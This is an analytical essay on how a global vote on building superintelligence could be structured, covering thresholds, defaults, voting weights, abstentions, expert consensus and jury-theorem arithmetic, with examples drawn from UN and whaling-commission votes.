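# Decision rules and voting weights for a global verdict on superintelligence

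## What would a global vote on superintelligence decide, and what makes up its voting rule?

A global vote on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, would decide whether anyone may build it. No government or international body plans to hold such a vote. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom tentatively defined superintelligence as any mind that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey of expert opinion, repeats his definition.

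A tool-only period is a time when the law allows narrow, controllable AI and prohibits superintelligence while the world decides. Hospitals could keep using a program that reads scans, and a laboratory could train a better one, but nobody could build a system meant to outperform people at everything.

The case for a collective verdict starts with who would bear the harm. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty to postpone building it, reports that many experts put the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction at around 10%. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites a 2024 survey of 2,778 researchers, in which between 37.8% and 51.4% saw at least a 10% chance of consequences as serious as extinction, though a majority remained optimistic. Nobody can check these estimates against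 past cases, because there are none. But the argument doesn't need an exact number. Extinction would also kill people in countries with no AI laboratories, who would have had no part in the decision to run the risk.

A second complaint is that all humanity would share the risks while the benefits went to the United States, China or both. A signatory of the Statement on Superintelligence, described below, argues this in the post *the perpetual technological cage*, adding that whoever built superintelligence first would stop others from following. The signatory might accept some risk if the benefits reached everyone.

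A prohibition also binds people who never agreed to it. By the treaty proposal's own account, postponement would forgo beneficial AI capabilities, possibly for decades, and some of the people who lost out would live in countries with no say in the treaty. The appeal to those left out is therefore a reason to ask them, but it doesn't show how they would answer.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

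In October 2025 this demand took written form in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, and the launch fell on 22 October, the date of Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). An undated count on the Statement's website gives 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō collected for the same petition. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence that stays in place until two conditions hold:

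1. "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
2. "strong public buy-in"

Both conditions must hold before anyone lifts the ban, and even then the Statement doesn't require anyone to lift it. It names no threshold, no electorate and no body to judge whether the conditions are met. "Strong" could mean 51% or 90%, and the public could be that of the United States, of the countries with AI laboratories, or of the whole world. The institute's own evidence doesn't settle which public is meant. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the institute's co-founder Anthony Aguirre complaining that AI developers never asked humanity for permission, whereas "We did", but the poll he meant covered only Americans.

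Signatories and critics have read very different policies into the same two lines. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, told the institute that the statement was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The policy writer Dean Ball objected that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign", and that he could not see how existing research could continue under a test of "until proven safe". *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), collects the replies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, conceded that the text was not a detailed policy proposal. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said people had rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour rules are far easier to carry out.

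Tegmark's comparison works as a defence of signing, but it also shows that a vote would need precise terms, since legislators who banned child labour eventually had to write down an age. One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met the two conditions, and suspected that they were a way to stop AI more or less forever. That suspicion looks fair if the threshold for public support is close to unanimity, but excessive if the threshold is low.

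The two conditions also call for different procedures. A vote can settle whether the public accepts the remaining risk, but whether a system can be controlled is a question of fact, and a majority can be wrong about it. A global vote could cover only public acceptance, after scientists had reported on control, or it could put the whole decision to the voters at once.

Governments have stopped well short of proposing a global vote on superintelligence or a rule for deciding one. In September 2026, 22 leaders and ministers signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which asked UN member states to explore an institution able to "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". These thresholds are levels of AI ability, not shares of a vote, and the call did not suggest what the convened states would decide or how. Aguirre's *Statement: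 World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026) noted that in the same week President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre's own demands were for individual countries to adopt licensing, liability and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities. In November, six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which called the risks "inherently global" and promised common testing methods.

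Some legislators want to decide the question through national law. A US bill of September 2026 would ban superintelligence permanently, which would leave no later verdict to plan for (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). In Britain, more than 70 members across both houses of Parliament backed a ban, but the government rejected the proposal (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

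### The parts of a voting rule

Any voting rule has six parts: the question, the default, the threshold, the voters, their weights, and the treatment of abstentions and absences. The UN General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure* cover most of them and are a convenient model, although the Assembly's resolutions are generally recommendations and would not by themselves stop anyone from building superintelligence.

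Voters could be asked to end a ban on building superintelligence, if one is in force (a motion to permit), or to impose one, if building is allowed (a motion to prohibit). The default is what stays or comes into force if no motion reaches the threshold. Ties also go to the default, at least in the General Assembly, where members vote again within 48 hours and the proposal counts as rejected if the votes are still equal.

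The threshold is the share of votes a motion needs to pass. A simple majority is more than half. A supermajority is a higher threshold short of unanimity, such as two thirds. In the General Assembly, ordinary questions need a simple majority, while "important questions", which include recommendations on international peace and security, need two thirds. A motion on superintelligence could arguably fall into either class. Members can add new classes of question to the two-thirds list by simple majority, so a simple majority could decide whether the later vote on superintelligence needs two thirds. Every threshold also implies a blocking minority, the smallest group whose refusal stops a motion.

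The voters might be governments, citizens in a worldwide referendum, or only the AI-developing countries, meaning the few whose firms or governments can train the most capable AI systems, above all the United States and China. Voting weight is how much a voter's or country's vote counts towards the threshold. In the UN General Assembly, each member has one vote, whatever its size. A double majority requires a motion to pass two counts, such as a majority of states and a majority of people.

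Abstentions and absences can reverse a result. The UN General Assembly treats members that abstain as not voting, so it counts only yes and no votes. More than half the members must be present for any decision. A UN legal opinion on the Assembly's rules distinguishes this ordinary count from an absolute majority, which is more than half of the entire membership and which a few procedural matters require. The gap between the two can be wide. In November 2026, a UN committee approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The 79 votes were 58% of the yes and no votes, but 43% of the total including abstentions.

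A voting rule can also prevent a few voters from passing a motion while the rest abstain. At review conferences of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, a motion on a matter of substance would need the support of two thirds of the states present and voting, and those two thirds would have to include at least half plus one of all the states taking part in the conference.

### Consensus and unanimity

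Unanimity requires every voter to vote in favour. Consensus means that a body adopts a decision without a vote because no participant formally objects. People often use the words interchangeably, but confusing them in a motion on superintelligence would have serious consequences.

*Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), a paper from the UN's disarmament office, gives cases that show how consensus differs from unanimity. In July 2025 a UN working group on the security of information technology adopted its final report by consensus, even though the United States dissociated itself from four of the paragraphs. It did not block the report. At a 2018 conference on small arms, the final document passed unanimously, by 98 votes to none, but it was not a consensus in the strict sense because delegations had objected to some paragraphs and forced votes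 on them.

Under consensus, a country can let a decision through without supporting it. It can also block one alone if it is willing to object in public. The chair has some power too. According to InforMEA, an information service on environmental treaties, the chair judges whether a consensus exists from the views delegates express and the sense of the meeting. But the chair cannot declare consensus over an open objection. In March 2013, when North Korea, Iran and Syria objected to the Arms Trade Treaty, some delegations argued that overwhelming support still amounted to consensus. The conference president ruled that it did not.

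The phrase "broad scientific consensus" in the Statement on Superintelligence suggests a large majority, but nobody has fixed its size. It can't mean the absence of a formal objection, because scientists have no presiding officer and a single dissenting researcher could then keep the ban in place indefinitely.

### One motion in a body of ten countries

A hypothetical vote among ten countries shows how much each part of the rule matters. Superintelligence is banned, and the countries vote on a motion to permit building it. Six vote yes, three vote no, and one abstains. Two of the six supporters are AI-developing countries. The supporters have 40% of the ten countries' combined population, the opponents 50%, and the abstaining country 10%. Each country's position is the same in every row of the table. Except where noted, each country has one vote and the ban stays if the motion fails.

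| Part changed | Rule | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | More than half of yes and no votes | 6 of 9 | Passes; building becomes legal |
| Threshold | Two thirds of yes and no votes | 6 of 9, exactly enough | Passes; building becomes legal |
| Threshold | Unanimity | 6 of 10 | Fails; ban stays |
| Abstentions | Two thirds of all ten members | 6, with 7 needed | Fails; ban stays |
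| Weights | More than half of yes and no votes, weighted by population | 40 of 90 | Fails; ban stays |
| Voters | Only the two AI-developing countries vote | 2 of 2 | Passes; building becomes legal |
| Question | Motion to prohibit, with building legal at the start; two thirds of all ten members | 3, with 7 needed | Fails; building stays legal |
| Default | Motion to permit; two thirds of all ten members, but the ban lapses if the motion fails | 6, with 7 needed | Fails; building becomes legal |

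The abstaining country can affect the outcome under either rule. If two thirds of all ten members must vote yes, its abstention and the three no votes form a blocking minority of four. If only yes and no votes count, the motion passes with six of nine votes, exactly two thirds. It would have failed had that country voted no, because six of ten is less than two thirds.

Absences work differently. Suppose the body borrows the General Assembly's rule that more than half the members must be present for a decision. If the three opponents and the undecided country stay away, six members remain and the motion passes by six to nothing. If one supporter is also absent, only five are present, so they cannot make a decision and the ban stays in place.

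Under consensus, the result would depend on whether any of the three opponents is willing to object. A single objection defeats the motion. If all three keep quiet, perhaps because a powerful neighbour has asked them to, permission passes with only six countries in favour. Under unanimity, the abstention alone would have stopped it.

This kind of counting shows which outcome a voting rule favours, which is the first of two tests for any rule. A rule favours an outcome when that outcome can win with less support than its rival needs. In the body of ten, a motion to permit that needs seven votes favours the ban, because four countries can keep the ban but seven are needed to end it. Voting theory and arithmetic are enough to answer most of that question.

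The second test is who would accept the result as fair, especially among the losers. If two AI-developing countries voted themselves permission to build superintelligence, the three opposing countries, with half the people, would have little reason to respect that decision. Those two might also ignore a ban kept in place by four countries that could not have built superintelligence anyway. Whether countries would accept a result can't be calculated, and nobody has ever held such a vote, so the evidence has to come from the record of existing international bodies, draft agreements on superintelligence, UN votes on AI and opinion research.

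## What happens if the vote fails to reach its threshold?

A high threshold makes it harder to change the existing rule, whether that rule bans or permits building superintelligence. Suppose 55% of voters favour building it, 45% oppose it, and a motion needs two thirds to pass. If building is banned, a motion to permit it gets 55% and fails, so the ban stays. If building is legal, a motion to prohibit it gets 45% and fails, so building can continue. Under a simple majority, building would be legal in both cases, since 55% is enough to lift a ban and 45% is too little to impose one.

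With a threshold of two thirds, the default applies whenever support for building lies between one third and two thirds. With a threshold of three quarters, it applies between one quarter and three quarters, so even a large majority can lose. Hardin reports that in the Future of Life Institute's US poll, 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the current unregulated development. If those 64% voted for a prohibition and everyone else voted no, the motion would miss two thirds and unregulated development would continue with 5% support.

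A failed vote leaves the existing rule in place, which has both helped and hurt supporters of whaling at the International Whaling Commission, an intergovernmental body. In 2024, 40 countries voted for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic and 14 voted against, according to Stanway, in *South Atlantic whale sanctuary plan blocked at international meeting*. That was 74%, and the motion needed 75%, so it would have passed if a single opponent had changed sides. Japan has also tried to scrap the commission's moratorium on commercial whaling ever since its adoption in 1982, according to the campaign group Humane Society International. Another campaign group complains in Earth Island Institute's *IWC Meeting 2024 Gains and Losses* that Japan cannot end the moratorium but can still help to block new protections.

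### If building is the default, each developer decides alone

When a motion to prohibit fails, there is no collective rule, and any developer with the means can go ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that a group in this position will act too often even if every member cares only about the common good.

In their model, each of N agents estimates the value of a project, and each estimate is the true value plus a random error. If the project is harmful, each agent has some probability p of overestimating its value so badly that it looks worthwhile. One such agent is enough for the project to go ahead, so the probability that it goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows. The outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, much as the highest bidder in an auction tends to be someone who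 has overvalued the prize.

Suppose ten developers each have a 10% chance of misjudging a system, independently of one another. The table gives the results for an unsafe system and for a safe one.

| Who must approve | Chance that an unsafe system goes ahead | Chance that a safe system goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer | About 65% | Almost 100% |
| At least six of ten | About 0.015% | About 99.8% |
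| All ten | One in ten billion | About 35% |

A unanimity rule lets a single mistaken pessimist stop a safe system. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, in which a single mistaken optimist can launch an unsafe system because no rule prevents it. A majority rule handles both problems well because the outcome doesn't depend on the most extreme estimate on either side.

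But this advantage depends on developers making their errors independently. Developers who read the same research and run the same safety tests may all make the same mistake. If all ten relied on one flawed test that passes an unsafe system 10% of the time, the chance of a disaster would be 10% under any of the three rules, so voting would not help. The model also leaves out profit and rivalry, which would make each developer more willing to see its own system as safe.

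In principle, developers could correct for the curse without a vote by going ahead only when a project looks much better than worthwhile. In the version of the model Bostrom and colleagues worked out, the right margin for four agents is one standard deviation of the estimation error. But each developer would have to know roughly how many others there are and trust them to apply the same margin.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise the objection to their own argument that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret US history of the Vietnam War, when most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases a reply on this concession. But acting alone can also do harm, as when Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia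 in 1859 for hunting, and they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Even if cases like Ellsberg's are more common than cases like Austin's, the average is a poor guide where one failure could kill everyone, because no later successes could make up for it.

### Should the default be not to build?

The main argument for a default of not building is that voters who wrongly refuse permission can grant it later, while those who wrongly grant it may not survive to reconsider. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a recorded debate with Dean Ball, Max Tegmark said that societies learned to make cars safer, with seat belts and speed limits, after many people had died. He argued that nobody would accept that method for hydrogen bombs, where one mistake is too many, and he thinks superintelligence is more dangerous still. He would rather have it safely in 20 years than in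 three, and use controllable tools until then.

But while the world waits, 170,000 people die each day from disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year, according to Bostrom (2026) in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He expects a successful superintelligence to prevent most of these deaths, and compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. In his simplest model, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 more with it, assuming medicine could then keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the probability that building it kills everyone at once, building it now raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

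That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be one third. The model also counts only people alive today, so it gives no weight to future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction. When Bostrom allows safety to improve over time, the best policy is often a short delay, typically of less than ten years, with longer waits if the initial risk is very high and safety research moves slowly. This is an argument against a long ban, but not against a short one. In his analysis, delay harms the old, the sick and the poor most, because they have less time to wait and less to lose.

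The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, replied that the argument never mentions consent. He concedes that requiring consent from everyone would amount to a blanket prohibition, but he considers a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable demand. His objection also exposes a weakness in the surgery comparison, because a patient can accept or refuse the risk for himself, whereas superintelligence would impose it on everybody, including those who said no. Bostrom could answer that nobody consented to the deaths that would continue under a ban either. The disagreement is over whether leaving things as they are needs the same justification as changing them. Most people would probably say it doesn't, which favours a default of not building, but a cancer patient in a country that had voted for permission might well disagree.

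The claim that a refusal is reversible also assumes that the ban can end. Bostrom lists as one danger a brief pause that "calcifies into a de facto permaban". He compares the decision to that of a swimmer who means to get into cold water but thinks "not today" every day. Even without such weakness of will, the people in charge may be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades, and their successors may feel the same. He thinks competition would normally prevent endless postponement, but worries about a coordinated international body with broad discretion over timing. A global vote would come close to creating such a body, as would the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, under which the ban stays unless a council agrees to change it.

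### Ball's objection and the replies

Ball's complaint that nobody would enjoy signing a workable version of the Statement mainly concerns how a ban would end. In The Cognitive Revolution debate, he argued that researchers cannot establish the safety of superintelligence by speculation and must build at least large parts of it to study under constraint. If the law bars everyone else from doing this, he argued, a specially approved group must do it, and that group would then have a monopoly on the technology, perhaps as a "global governmental cartel". Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing*, which describes his original post, adds that the group's members would be governments, which already control armies and police.

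Ball told 80,000 Hours that the chance of something he would call superintelligence within 20 years was more than 80%. But he thinks catastrophe is very unlikely, whereas Tegmark puts the chance of losing control above 90% if AI stays unregulated. Ball also defends a high threshold for new restrictions. He says the American founders made laws hard to pass because laws give power to people who can use force. A high threshold would keep superintelligence legal by default and put the burden on those who want a ban.

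Mowshowitz replied that if the only alternative to a powerful global body is to build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible, signing up to that would not be pleasant either. He doubted that these were the only two choices. The blogger Scott Alexander asked why Ball's version of a ban would be worse than doing nothing. Another commentator, Simeon, pointed out that governments already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power, and thought that developers could prove safety before building. Mowshowitz doubted that they could, since people reduce the risk of most technologies to an acceptable level and never prove it to be zero.

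In the debate, Tegmark proposed licensing AI much as governments license medicines and nuclear reactors. A company would have to persuade independent experts that its system was controllable, just as, he said, a reactor company must show that it expects less than one meltdown in 10,000 years. The law would not need to define superintelligence. Ball replied that aviation regulators check an aircraft's parts against known standards, but that no such standards exist for a system that can do almost anything. He also feared that industries threatened by AI would use licensing to protect themselves, for example by demanding proof that a model won't eliminate jobs.

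These replies weaken the claim that a ban must end in a monopoly, because a regulator could license several laboratories. But Bostrom expects safety work to be most productive once researchers have a working system to study, so a ban strict enough to prevent any such system could still keep them from gathering the evidence that would justify lifting the ban. Whoever drafts the rules for a tool-only period would have to say which experiments remain legal and who may run them.

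### Who could certify a scientific consensus?

The Statement's other condition is broad scientific consensus, and somebody has to judge when that exists. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, found no established process for reaching consensus on AI policy. In October 2025, he proposed that NeurIPS, a research conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, take on the task. It would begin with a standing working group, a special track for papers, and surveys of researchers before and after public debates. The UN had already set up a scientific panel on AI, but its exact function was still unclear.

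His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Governments and organisations nominate experts, who meet repeatedly and seek agreement by discussion, without voting. When they cannot agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities, and can record dissent in the report. Governments then edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science.

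A panel of this kind would report a range of probabilities and a degree of agreement rather than a yes or no. Somebody would still have to decide whether, say, broad agreement that the risk of losing control is below 1% was good enough. The IPCC describes its work as relevant to policy but not prescriptive, so that decision would be left to the voters or written into the treaty that set up the vote.

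Critics whom Bommasani cites say that the IPCC's search for consensus favours expected outcomes, on which scientists can agree, and plays down extreme ones. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a panel might agree on nearly everything except the question being voted on. Continued disagreement would keep a ban in place if the panel had to certify safety before the ban could be lifted, but would let building continue if the panel had to certify danger before it could be stopped.

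NeurIPS also depends on the AI industry for much of its funding, and people from the industry help lead it. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules could manage this, but his examples are narrower matters, such as which tests of AI models are trustworthy. For a decision worth a fortune to some companies, Tegmark's requirement that the experts have no money at stake seems more appropriate, even though it would exclude many people who know the systems best.

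### Expiry dates and repeat votes

A ban can have a fixed end. In mid-1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. As Bostrom and colleagues recount, the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where the scientists broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming. But they were a fairly small professional community, and they wrote the conditions for their own return to work. For superintelligence, Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a finite period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle.

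Giving a ban an expiry date changes the default, so that the ban ends if a vote to renew it fails. If renewal takes two thirds of the vote, just over a third is enough to end the ban, and it would lapse even if 60% wanted to keep it. Renewal by simple majority would keep the ban in place for as long as most voters want it. An expiry date also gives developers a day to prepare for. Bostrom warns that if hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI could advance explosively when the pause ends, and more dangerously than at a steady pace.

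Scheduled re-votes leave the ban in force but guarantee another chance to lift it. They achieve little if support stays below the threshold. The whale sanctuary has come up at almost every meeting of the commission since 1999 and failed each time, according to The Maritime Executive's *IWC Member States Block Plans to Restart Commercial Whaling*. Support can still shift between votes. At the commission's 67th meeting, Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded 39 votes in favour and 25 against, or 61%. By 2024 the share had risen to 74%, almost entirely because fewer members voted against the sanctuary.

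The threshold could also drop with each attempt, for example from two thirds to 60% and then to a simple majority. If support stayed at 55%, a motion to permit building superintelligence would fail twice and pass the third time, so the default would delay building but not prevent it permanently.

Repeated votes create the same problem as the unilateralist's curse, because a single approval is enough to end a ban. If each vote had an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe system, the chance of at least one wrong approval in ten votes would be 65%. Requiring two approvals in a row would cut it to about 8%, but people would have to wait one vote longer for a safe system.

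## How large a majority should permission to build require?

Voting theory has good arguments for simple majority rule, but they rest on assumptions that would not hold for a motion to permit superintelligence. Most people would probably expect such a motion to pass with more than half the votes.

### The case for a simple majority

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that simple majority is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* states them roughly as follows:

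- Universal domain: the rule gives a result, which may be a tie, for every possible combination of votes.
- Anonymity: the result depends on how many people vote each way, and never on who they are.
- Neutrality: if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too.
- Positive responsiveness: votes moving towards an option never hurt it, and if the result was a tie, one such vote breaks it.

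Anonymity means that only the number of votes on each side matters. With an even number of voters, neutrality then makes an even split a tie, because swapping the two sides leaves the count unchanged. Under positive responsiveness, a single vote switched to one side breaks that tie in its favor, and further votes for that side cannot undo the result.

Requiring a two-thirds majority for permission breaks neutrality, because the ban stays whether 60% vote to build or 60% vote against building.

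The Rae-Taylor theorem assumes that each voter is equally likely to favour either option, and gets a benefit of 1 when the result matches their vote and 0 when it doesn't. Under these assumptions, simple majority gives everyone the highest expected benefit. With three voters, each is on the winning side 75% of the time under simple majority, but only 62.5% of the time if change requires unanimity.

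The 18th-century French mathematician Condorcet gave a reason to trust majorities on questions of fact. Suppose a system is either safe or unsafe, and each of n voters independently has the same probability p, greater than one half, of judging it correctly. The probability that a majority is right is the sum of C(n, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(n − h) over every h greater than n/2, where C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose h voters out of n. If p is 0.6, the majority is right about 73% of the time in a group of nine and about 99.75% of the time in a group of 193, one for each member of the UN. When safe and unsafe systems are equally likely beforehand, no other voting rule is right more often.

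### Do the assumptions hold for superintelligence?

The Rae-Taylor theorem assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. If each opponent would lose s times as much from permission as each supporter would gain, permission raises total welfare only when the share voting yes is greater than s / (1 + s). This threshold is two thirds when opponents have twice as much at stake, and three quarters when they have three times as much.

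But supporters and opponents would share many of the stakes in this vote. Both would die in an extinction, and both could benefit from new medicines if all went well. Some people's stakes do differ, since a dying patient has less to lose than a healthy child. But much of the disagreement is about how likely disaster is, and Condorcet's model is better suited to that question.

Condorcet's theorem is about how often the group is right, so it gives equal weight to both kinds of mistake. A jury makes a worse mistake by convicting an innocent person than by acquitting a guilty one, and many people would say that wrongly building superintelligence is worse than wrongly refusing to build it. Condorcet's model can account for the difference.

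Suppose that, before the vote, the system is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and that each voter independently judges it correctly with probability p. A yes vote is then p / (1 − p) times as likely if the system is safe as if it is unsafe. The ratio is inverted for a no vote, so one yes and one no cancel out. If m is the number of yes votes minus the number of no votes, the odds that the system is safe are therefore (p / (1 − p))^m to 1. List (2004) points out in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* that the evidence depends on this margin, whatever the size of the electorate or the percentage in favour.

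Now let wrongly building cost L times as much as wrongly refusing. Building has the lower expected cost when the odds of safety are greater than L to 1, which means that

m > ln L / ln(p / (1 − p)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For p = 0.6 and L = 100, this is 4.605 divided by 0.405, so the yes votes must outnumber the no votes by more than 11.4.

| Independent voters | Yes votes needed | Share of the vote |
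|---|---|---|
| 9 | No result is enough | None |
| 12 | 12 | 100% |
| 36 | 24 | 67% |
| 101 | 57 | 56% |
| 193 | 103 | 53% |
| 1,001 | 507 | 51% |

On these figures, nine people could never justify building, because even a unanimous vote would put the odds of safety at only 38 to 1. A unanimous vote of twelve would put them at 130 to 1. If 103 of 193 voters think the system is safe and 90 think it is unsafe, that is better evidence of safety than the unanimous vote of twelve.

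A higher threshold can do worse. The next table compares three thresholds for the same 193 voters.

| Threshold | Chance that a safe system passes | Chance that an unsafe system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 97 votes (simple majority) | 99.75% | 0.25% |
| 103 votes | About 97% | About 0.01% |
| 129 votes (two thirds) | About 3% | Almost zero |

Suppose half of all systems are safe, a wrong refusal does 1 unit of harm and a wrong approval does 100. The average harm per decision is then about 0.13 under simple majority, 0.02 if 103 votes are required and 0.49 if two thirds are required. The two-thirds rule does the most harm because only about 60% of voters recognise a safe system as safe, so it rejects nearly all safe systems. List proves that whenever the required share is greater than p, the probability that a voter recognises a safe system as safe, the chance of approving a safe system falls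 towards zero as the electorate grows.

People will disagree strongly about L. In Bostrom's simplest model, each person loses 40 years of life from wrongly building and 1,360 from wrongly refusing, so L is about 0.03. Permission should then pass even with a minority of 93 votes for and 100 against. Someone who counts all future generations might set L at a million, which raises the requirement to 114 of the 193 votes, or 59%. Even this large a disagreement about values moves the threshold by only 11 percentage points, because the formula uses the logarithm of L.

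The voters' accuracy makes a bigger difference. If each voter is right only 51% of the time, permission needs 155 of the 193 votes, or 80%, when L is 100. If voters are wrong more often than right, a large majority for building is evidence against building. Voters could be wrong that often about superintelligence, since nobody has built one and they have no record of past judgements to learn from.

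Initial pessimism about safety also raises the required margin, though not by much. In List's calculations, if the chance of safety before the vote were one in 1,000, voters with p = 0.6 would need a margin of 29 votes to make safety 99% certain. In an electorate of 600, 315 votes would be enough.

### How many independent judgements would there be?

The case for a low threshold in a large electorate depends on voters making mistakes independently. Secret ballots don't guarantee this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), voters who have never influenced one another can still make the same mistake because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts and methods. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that many expert panels are in this situation. Governments deciding on superintelligence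 would probably rely on the same few safety tests, and many would take advice from the same scientists.

Countries also follow allies. If 193 governments copied nine leaders, a vote of 193 to none would reflect only nine independent judgements and could not justify building when p is 0.6 and L is 100. With twelve leaders, all twelve would have to agree. With 36 leaders whose blocs were the same size, 24 would have to agree, which is two thirds. On these figures, a two-thirds threshold makes sense if the 193 countries make about 36 independent judgements. Nobody knows the real number, but it is surely well below 193. Countries' influence on each other's votes is therefore a better reason for a supermajority than the size of the catastrophe alone.

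A supermajority helps only if it brings in people who reached their conclusions separately. Twenty more votes from countries that all read the same report add very little. Approval by a few countries with their own scientists and test facilities could be worth more, if they had not relied on each other's results.

If everyone relies on the same evidence, voting adds as little as it did for the ten developers who shared one flawed test. If the shared tests have a 5% chance of being wrong, even a unanimous vote to build would put the odds of safety at only 19 to 1, so when L is 100, voters should refuse and ask for better tests.

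List shows that the percentage itself can matter when voters are better at recognising one kind of system than the other. Suppose voters lean towards approval, voting yes on 80% of safe systems but also on 40% of unsafe ones. Each yes vote then doubles the odds that a system is safe, and each no vote cuts them to a third. With L at 100, permission needs 121 of 193 votes, or 63%. As the electorate grows, the required share falls towards 61% rather than one half. If voters lean towards caution, the required share can fall below half.

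*What is special about the proportion?*, also by List, finds that percentages can matter when voters' competence depends on the size of the group. For example, people in a large electorate might study the question less because each vote is unlikely to decide the outcome. Both results can be used to defend fixed supermajorities, but anyone using the first would have to show that voters are too optimistic.

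### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of deciding

Condorcet's model leaves out the effort of getting enough people to agree. Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, asked what threshold a self-interested person would choose before knowing which side he or she would be on in later votes. Such a person would compare two costs:

- The cost of being outvoted falls as the threshold rises. It reaches zero at unanimity, since nobody then has to accept a decision they oppose.
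- The cost of reaching a decision rises with the threshold, and it rises steeply near the end. When a proposal needs only some of the votes, its supporters can ignore anyone who asks too much and turn to someone else. When it needs every vote, each voter can hold out for the whole benefit.

The best threshold minimises the sum of the two costs. This gives no particular reason to choose one half, and Buchanan and Tullock saw little reason to prefer 51% to 49%.

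When a decision could gravely harm someone, the risk to them from being outvoted stays high until almost everyone must agree. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of zoning, where a city board may need the consent of nearly all the neighbouring owners to change the permitted use of a plot, because the change could badly damage their property. Superintelligence could kill people, so someone reasoning this way would want a very high threshold for permission to build it.

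The same reasoning supports a low threshold for a motion to prohibit. Private developers would then be the ones putting others at risk, like the owner of the smoking factory chimney that Buchanan and Tullock describe. A high threshold would make it harder for the people at risk to stop them.

But when bargaining fails or drags on, people also lose the benefits an agreement would have brought. If one country delays a safe system for ten years while it bargains for a larger share of the profits, people will die in those years of diseases the system could have cured. Requiring near-unanimity in a ballot of 193 governments would give many of them a chance to bargain like this.

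Another problem is that Buchanan and Tullock assume the person choosing a voting rule doesn't know which side he or she will be on. They say their analysis has little relevance to societies with permanent, predictable coalitions, one of which has a clear advantage when people choose the rules. Governments already know that the United States and China are in the best position to build superintelligence, so each can work out which threshold suits it before anyone has agreed to hold a vote.

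### Are supermajorities unfair?

Critics object that supermajority rules favour the default for no good reason. *Special Majorities Rationalized* (Goodin and List, 2003) quotes the political theorist Brian Barry's complaint that the existing arrangement often couldn't win the required majority either.

A supermajority for permission also gives opponents more influence than supporters. At a threshold of two thirds, it takes two yes votes to balance one no. Among 193 voters, 65 could block permission, while 129 would be needed to grant it. Supermajorities protect only minorities that prefer the default, though they are often said to protect minorities in general. A minority of dying patients who wanted to take the risk would get no protection.

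The political scientist Ganghof argues that if democracy starts from equality, and people reasonably disagree about the reasons for departing from it, majority rule is justified by default. This is a serious objection to requiring a larger majority for permission to build. The usual reason for a high threshold is that wrongly building is much worse than wrongly refusing, and many supporters of building reject that claim. They could fairly say that their opponents had based the voting rule on a claim that is itself in dispute.

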